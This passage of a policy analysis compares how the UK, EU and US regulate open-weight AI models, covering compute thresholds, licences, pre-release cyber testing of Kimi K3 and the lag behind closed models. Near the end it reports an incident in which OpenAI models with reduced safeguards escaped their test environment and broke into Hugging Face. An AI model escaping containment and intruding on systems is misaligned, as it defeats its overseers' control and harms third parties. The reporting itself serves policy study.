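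Criminal law is the most promising of these for weights already in circulation, because it applies to the person in Britain who uses them. The government has already taken this approach in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, which included an offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. People often make such tools by fine-tuning open-weight image models. Enforcing this kind of offence doesn't require the original developer's cooperation, but the police still have to find the person who has the file.

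In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers can pass liability on to the often less powerful organisations that use their systems. It argued that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. That principle is harder to apply to open models, because only the developer can filter the training data but the user alone decides what to connect the model to. Open-model licences also usually disclaim all liability.

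The government conventionally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. Ministers responded informally much sooner.

### International agreement first

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which Downing Street published, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue through the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

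There is a good case for that order with open weights, because a file published in one country is available in all of them. The G20 includes both the US and China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. Its members would have little existing agreement to build on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the EU, the US, China, the UK and international forums, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

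Agreement on anything that would delay a release is hard to get. The US has reportedly exempted open-weight models from its voluntary review, and the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members sign. The compact's independent checks would affect open models only if they took place before publication, and the US government has so far shown little interest in requiring that.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further than Burnham on 6 December, when he told the BBC that independent testing before release shouldn't become a legal duty in Britain. His main worry was that Britain might pass such a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that no country could solve the problem with a law of its own. He argued that the most advanced models appear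 first in the US and then, after a lag, in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

### How far the access argument applies to open weights

Reynolds made two arguments, one about losing access and one about jurisdiction, and open weights affect them in opposite ways.

The argument about access is strongest for closed models. A company that dislikes a British testing law can decline to offer its model in Britain, and a study that Smith cites found that developers already delay or withhold some releases there. Open weights are much harder to withhold from one country. A developer can exclude British users in its licence, as Meta did to companies and individuals based in the EU with Llama 4. Models already released under permissive licences would stay available to everyone. Britain could still lose access to some new models, but the loss would fall mainly on the businesses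 that ministers want to use AI, because they would respect the licence and criminals would download the weights anyway.

The argument about jurisdiction is stronger for open models. A closed-model company has British customers and revenue to lose, which gives the government some leverage. A foreign lab that gives its weights away may have neither, so it could ignore a British law with few consequences. Reynolds's point that one country can't eliminate the risk through its own laws is hard to dispute when somebody in another country can publish a model to the whole world.

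Access to closed models also helps the government prepare for open ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, according to a July estimate by AISI cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). AISI's tests of closed models therefore give the government the kind of early warning that NTIA wanted. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The risk of losing that warning is probably the best reason for someone worried about open weights to share Reynolds's caution.

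But Britain can lose access to American models even if it passes no law regulating them. In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned about dependence on models under US control and cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). Avoiding regulation may help keep American companies cooperative, but it doesn't prevent the American government from restricting access.

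Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true for much of what businesses do with open weights. Parliament can regulate a company that builds a medical chatbot on a Chinese model and sells it to British hospitals, as well as a British data centre that hosts the model.

Parliament could also require tests only before an irreversible release. Such a law would give the American companies whose cooperation AISI most needs little reason to leave, because they mainly sell access to closed models. Reynolds's argument about access would then be much weaker. The law would apply to developers with a presence in Britain, such as Stability AI, which makes the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, and Google DeepMind, which publishes the open-weight Gemma models. Both are based in London. It would have much less effect on Moonshot or DeepSeek.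 Ministers would have to decide whether testing open-weight models was worth putting developers in Britain at a disadvantage to competitors beyond the law's reach.

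## The same releases under the three approaches

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each was among the strongest open-weight models when it was released, but they differ in size, licence and the rules that applied at the time.

### How much computation each model took

The rule of thumb for training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For R1 and K3, the number of weights should include only those used for each token, since the rest don't add to the computation. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which split most of their weights into sub-networks called experts and use only a few experts per token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

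Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The further training adds to that total, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the updated R1 of May 2025.

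K3 is harder to place. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Its predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Training K3 on the same number would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's 10^25 threshold, which it would cross at about 16 trillion tokens.

K3 probably did cross it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made an intermediate model, K2.5, by training K2 on another 15 trillion tokens. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2 and K2.5 combined, its training took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. After the main training run, Moonshot used a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the European Commission counts that compute too.

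### What each developer had to do

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 23 July 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 to 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Licence passes the EU's open-source test | No | Yes | No |
| EU duties | All, including systemic risk, by August 2027 | Copyright policy and training summary, by August 2027 | Documentation and copyright from release, probably systemic risk too |
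| AI-specific duties in the US before release | None | None | None |
| AI-specific duties in the UK before release | None | None | None |

Llama 3.1 has the heaviest EU duties on paper. Its training compute puts it in the systemic-risk category, and it wouldn't qualify as open source anyway because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. But Meta released it nine days before the AI Act came into force and has until August 2027 to comply. By then, Meta could reasonably argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced.

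DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and trained it with well under 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act therefore requires DeepSeek only to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. R1 did more than any other model to convince Western governments that Chinese open models could compete, but it has the lightest EU duties of the three releases.

K3's licence is stricter than its predecessor's. K2's largest commercial users had to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new clause under which companies that sell access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates took in more than $20 million over 12 months. This clause fails the EU test. Moonshot doesn't claim to pass it, and calls the model "open weight" throughout. Moonshot must therefore provide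 the full documentation, and if K3 did cross 10^25 FLOP, the company also had to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks.

Moonshot didn't need the European Commission's approval to release the weights. The Commission's enforcement powers began six days after the release, so it can now fine Moonshot but can't retrieve the weights.

The US required nothing of the three developers before release. Llama 3.1 was below the 10^26 reporting threshold, and R1 came out the day President Trump revoked the order that set the threshold. K3 comes from a Chinese company, and the 2026 testing framework is voluntary and reportedly covers only closed US models.

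The US government has some power over K3 after release, and the new licence increases it. The newsletter Interconnected points out that American hosting companies now need contracts with Moonshot. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, those contracts would become illegal, though private copies would keep running.

Britain required nothing either, though AISI can test any model it can download.

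### The eleven days before K3's weights came out

The most useful check on K3 before the weights came out was voluntary, and it was possible only because Moonshot released a hosted version first. The company opened K3 to customers on its own servers on 16 July, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted version and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

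One test simulated an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't block the attempts. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

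The evidence on K3 is mixed under NTIA's marginal-risk conditions. K3 got further in the attack than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, which averaged step 11, so models already in circulation didn't offer the same help. Four closed models had completed the attack in earlier tests, but the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers face. However, the hosted K3 already helped with attacks, so publishing the weights removed few refusals. Moonshot did give up the ability to watch for attackers and ban them.

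That amounts to some marginal risk, but no agency has published a threshold for deciding whether it was enough to justify a restriction. Neither institute could have delayed the release, even if the results had been much worse. The Commission might be able to delay a release in a similar case today, since the AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability and a hosted model is already on the market, but it would have to act within days.

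### Compute or capability as the trigger

Few commentators compare all three jurisdictions. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025, covers the EU, the US, the UK and China, but it describes a British AI bill as expected that year. A July 2026 report by OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology in Britain, also covers all three. Narrower comparisons are more common. For example, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (Meyer and Tsang, 2024) compares the US with the EU but leaves out the UK.

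Meyer and Tsang, lawyers at Fenwick, argue that the tenfold difference between the EU and US thresholds reflects different regulatory philosophies. As of April 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold covered existing models, while the US threshold was for gathering evidence about future ones. Llama 3.1 405B, released between the date of their data and the date of their article, fits this account because its training compute falls between the two thresholds.

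A rule that presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP fits later open-weight models much less well. It would cover the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but not the May 2025 version of R1, which took less than a fifth as much. Yet R1 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale combining many benchmarks, with 142 to GPT-4's 126.

Epoch AI's data include eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 with estimates from 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Like R1, all eight are below the EU threshold. The largest, Kimi K2.5, scores 148, two points less than OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and used perhaps eleven times as much computation, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Efficiency also keeps improving. Moonshot reports that K3 gets roughly 2.5 times as much out of its training computation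 as K2 did. These results support NTIA's doubts about fixed numerical thresholds.

Officials can use compute as a criterion before a model exists, when nobody can test its capabilities. As Pinsent Masons notes, the Act assumes that developers know before training ends that they will cross a threshold. Compute is also a recorded quantity, whereas a benchmark score depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's abilities. Even NTIA accepted compute as an initial way to pick out models for closer study.

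The EU's compute threshold can miss a dangerous open-weight model, whose weights may then be public before anyone has evaluated it. Catching a harmless model is less serious, because the developer does some paperwork and can contest the classification. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the evidence for doing so will often come from people who have already downloaded it. A lower compute threshold that triggered only a capability test would miss fewer dangerous models but require testing more models overall.

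### How long the warning lasts

NTIA's plan to monitor now and restrict later depends on how long policymakers have to act before open models match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this gap for cyberattack skills in July 2026. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model it matched, then counted the months between their releases.

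GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched a closed model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI trusts the longer figure less because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

Other measurements don't agree that the gap is closing:

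| Who measured | What they compared | Lag behind closed or frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |

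On Epoch AI's index, the lag grew slightly between the two measurements. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while AISI found the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks, so the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests.

Commentators disagree about how much K3 narrowed the gap. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated from the launch results that it had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, replied in effect that nothing unusual had happened, since K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

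Any of these figures leaves enough time to test a model but not to pass a law. AISI and CAISI published results on K3 a week after its launch, while Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still in Parliament a year after its introduction. Monitoring can therefore prevent a dangerous release only if the government already has the power to delay it when the warning comes.

An average lag is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in cyber skills that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have put open-weight equivalents between August and November, though AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those advances. K3 hadn't matched them by July. In 41 attempts to turn a known software flaw into an attack, it never gained full control of the target,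 while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

AISI sees the runway mainly as time for defenders to prepare, which requires no power over developers. The end of the runway matters because open models are cheap to use as well as uncontrolled. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

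### Whether rules keep models away

Some data support Reynolds's worry about losing access to frontier models. The Centre for the Governance of AI study that Smith cites in his UnHerd article used the US as its baseline and found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU.

It is hard to blame the AI Act for most of this, because Britain has no such law and its figure is 7 per cent. Data protection rules or companies' commercial priorities might explain the British figure. At most, the Act might account for the difference of four percentage points, and other EU digital laws could explain part of that.

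The two percentages also don't separate open models from closed ones, and the comparison works poorly for open weights. A company can launch a chatbot in America in March and in France in June, but weights posted in America are available in France the same day. A developer worried about EU law can exclude Europeans in the licence or not publish the weights at all. If it doesn't publish them, Americans can't get them either, and a study that takes American releases as its baseline would record no delay. The figures therefore miss most of the potential downside of regulating open models.

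### The case for leaving release free

The advocacy group Public Knowledge welcomed NTIA's report in 2024. Its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, argued that many of the reasons people gave for restricting weights lacked concrete evidence. Restrictions would also sacrifice competition and much of what outside researchers learn about AI bias and how models work.

That was a fair reading of the evidence in July 2024. But the argument relied on a lack of evidence, so it is weaker now that an open-weight model has completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. Public Knowledge also supported building the government's capacity to monitor and respond, so its argument allows for a different conclusion later.

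OpenUK's argument would still hold if some models tested badly, because it is about who controls the technology. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, writes that American restrictions on chips and on access to some AI models have pushed users in other countries towards Chinese open models, and that governments need open source to reduce their dependence on US technology. A British hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, because a release is permanent, which is also why a dangerous release is so serious.

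OpenUK has a stake in this because it partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2. There are also two good objections to its argument. Testing future models before release doesn't take older models away from people who have already downloaded them. Open weights also don't end dependence on foreign companies for the next model. Moonshot, for example, tightened its licence between K2 and K3.

### The case for testing first

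*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Riskier models would get more limited access. The paper's best argument is that one company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish while a less careful one publishes a similar model after minimal evaluation. The paper adds that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

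The difficulty is setting the burden of proof. A developer can't test every modification that others might make to its weights, so a strict standard would block nearly every advanced release, while K3 might have met a lenient one.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, made a more limited proposal in a July 2026 post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes it as mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with smaller developers exempt. Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation of other companies' models, but it didn't ask for a ban on open weights.

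Critics called this regulatory capture, since a large company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the exemption for small developers is the right answer, provided AI companies don't set the thresholds alone. Opponents also have interests at stake. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among 25 companies that signed an open letter that month urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, and Nvidia sells the chips that many people run these models on.

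Mishcon de Reya's strongest objection is based on an incident the same month. During an internal test of hacking skills, closed OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. The incident is strong evidence against treating closed models as safe, and it gives defenders a reason to want open ones. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's proposal, which would test both kinds, but it suggests that compulsory testing would need tight security.

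The firm also argues that keeping weights closed only delays access, because capable states will steal or build what they want. In AISI's view, however, defenders need the extra time, and most criminals don't have a state's resources.

Enforcement is the harder problem. An American testing law would bind Meta and OpenAI directly, but it would reach Moonshot mainly through its American customers and hosts. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by pairing tests with chip controls, which could slow a foreign developer that ignores the tests. Chips are scarce and physically traceable, unlike copies of a file, which cost almost nothing to make. Mishcon de Reya concludes that controlling access to computing power is the only realistically enforceable option.
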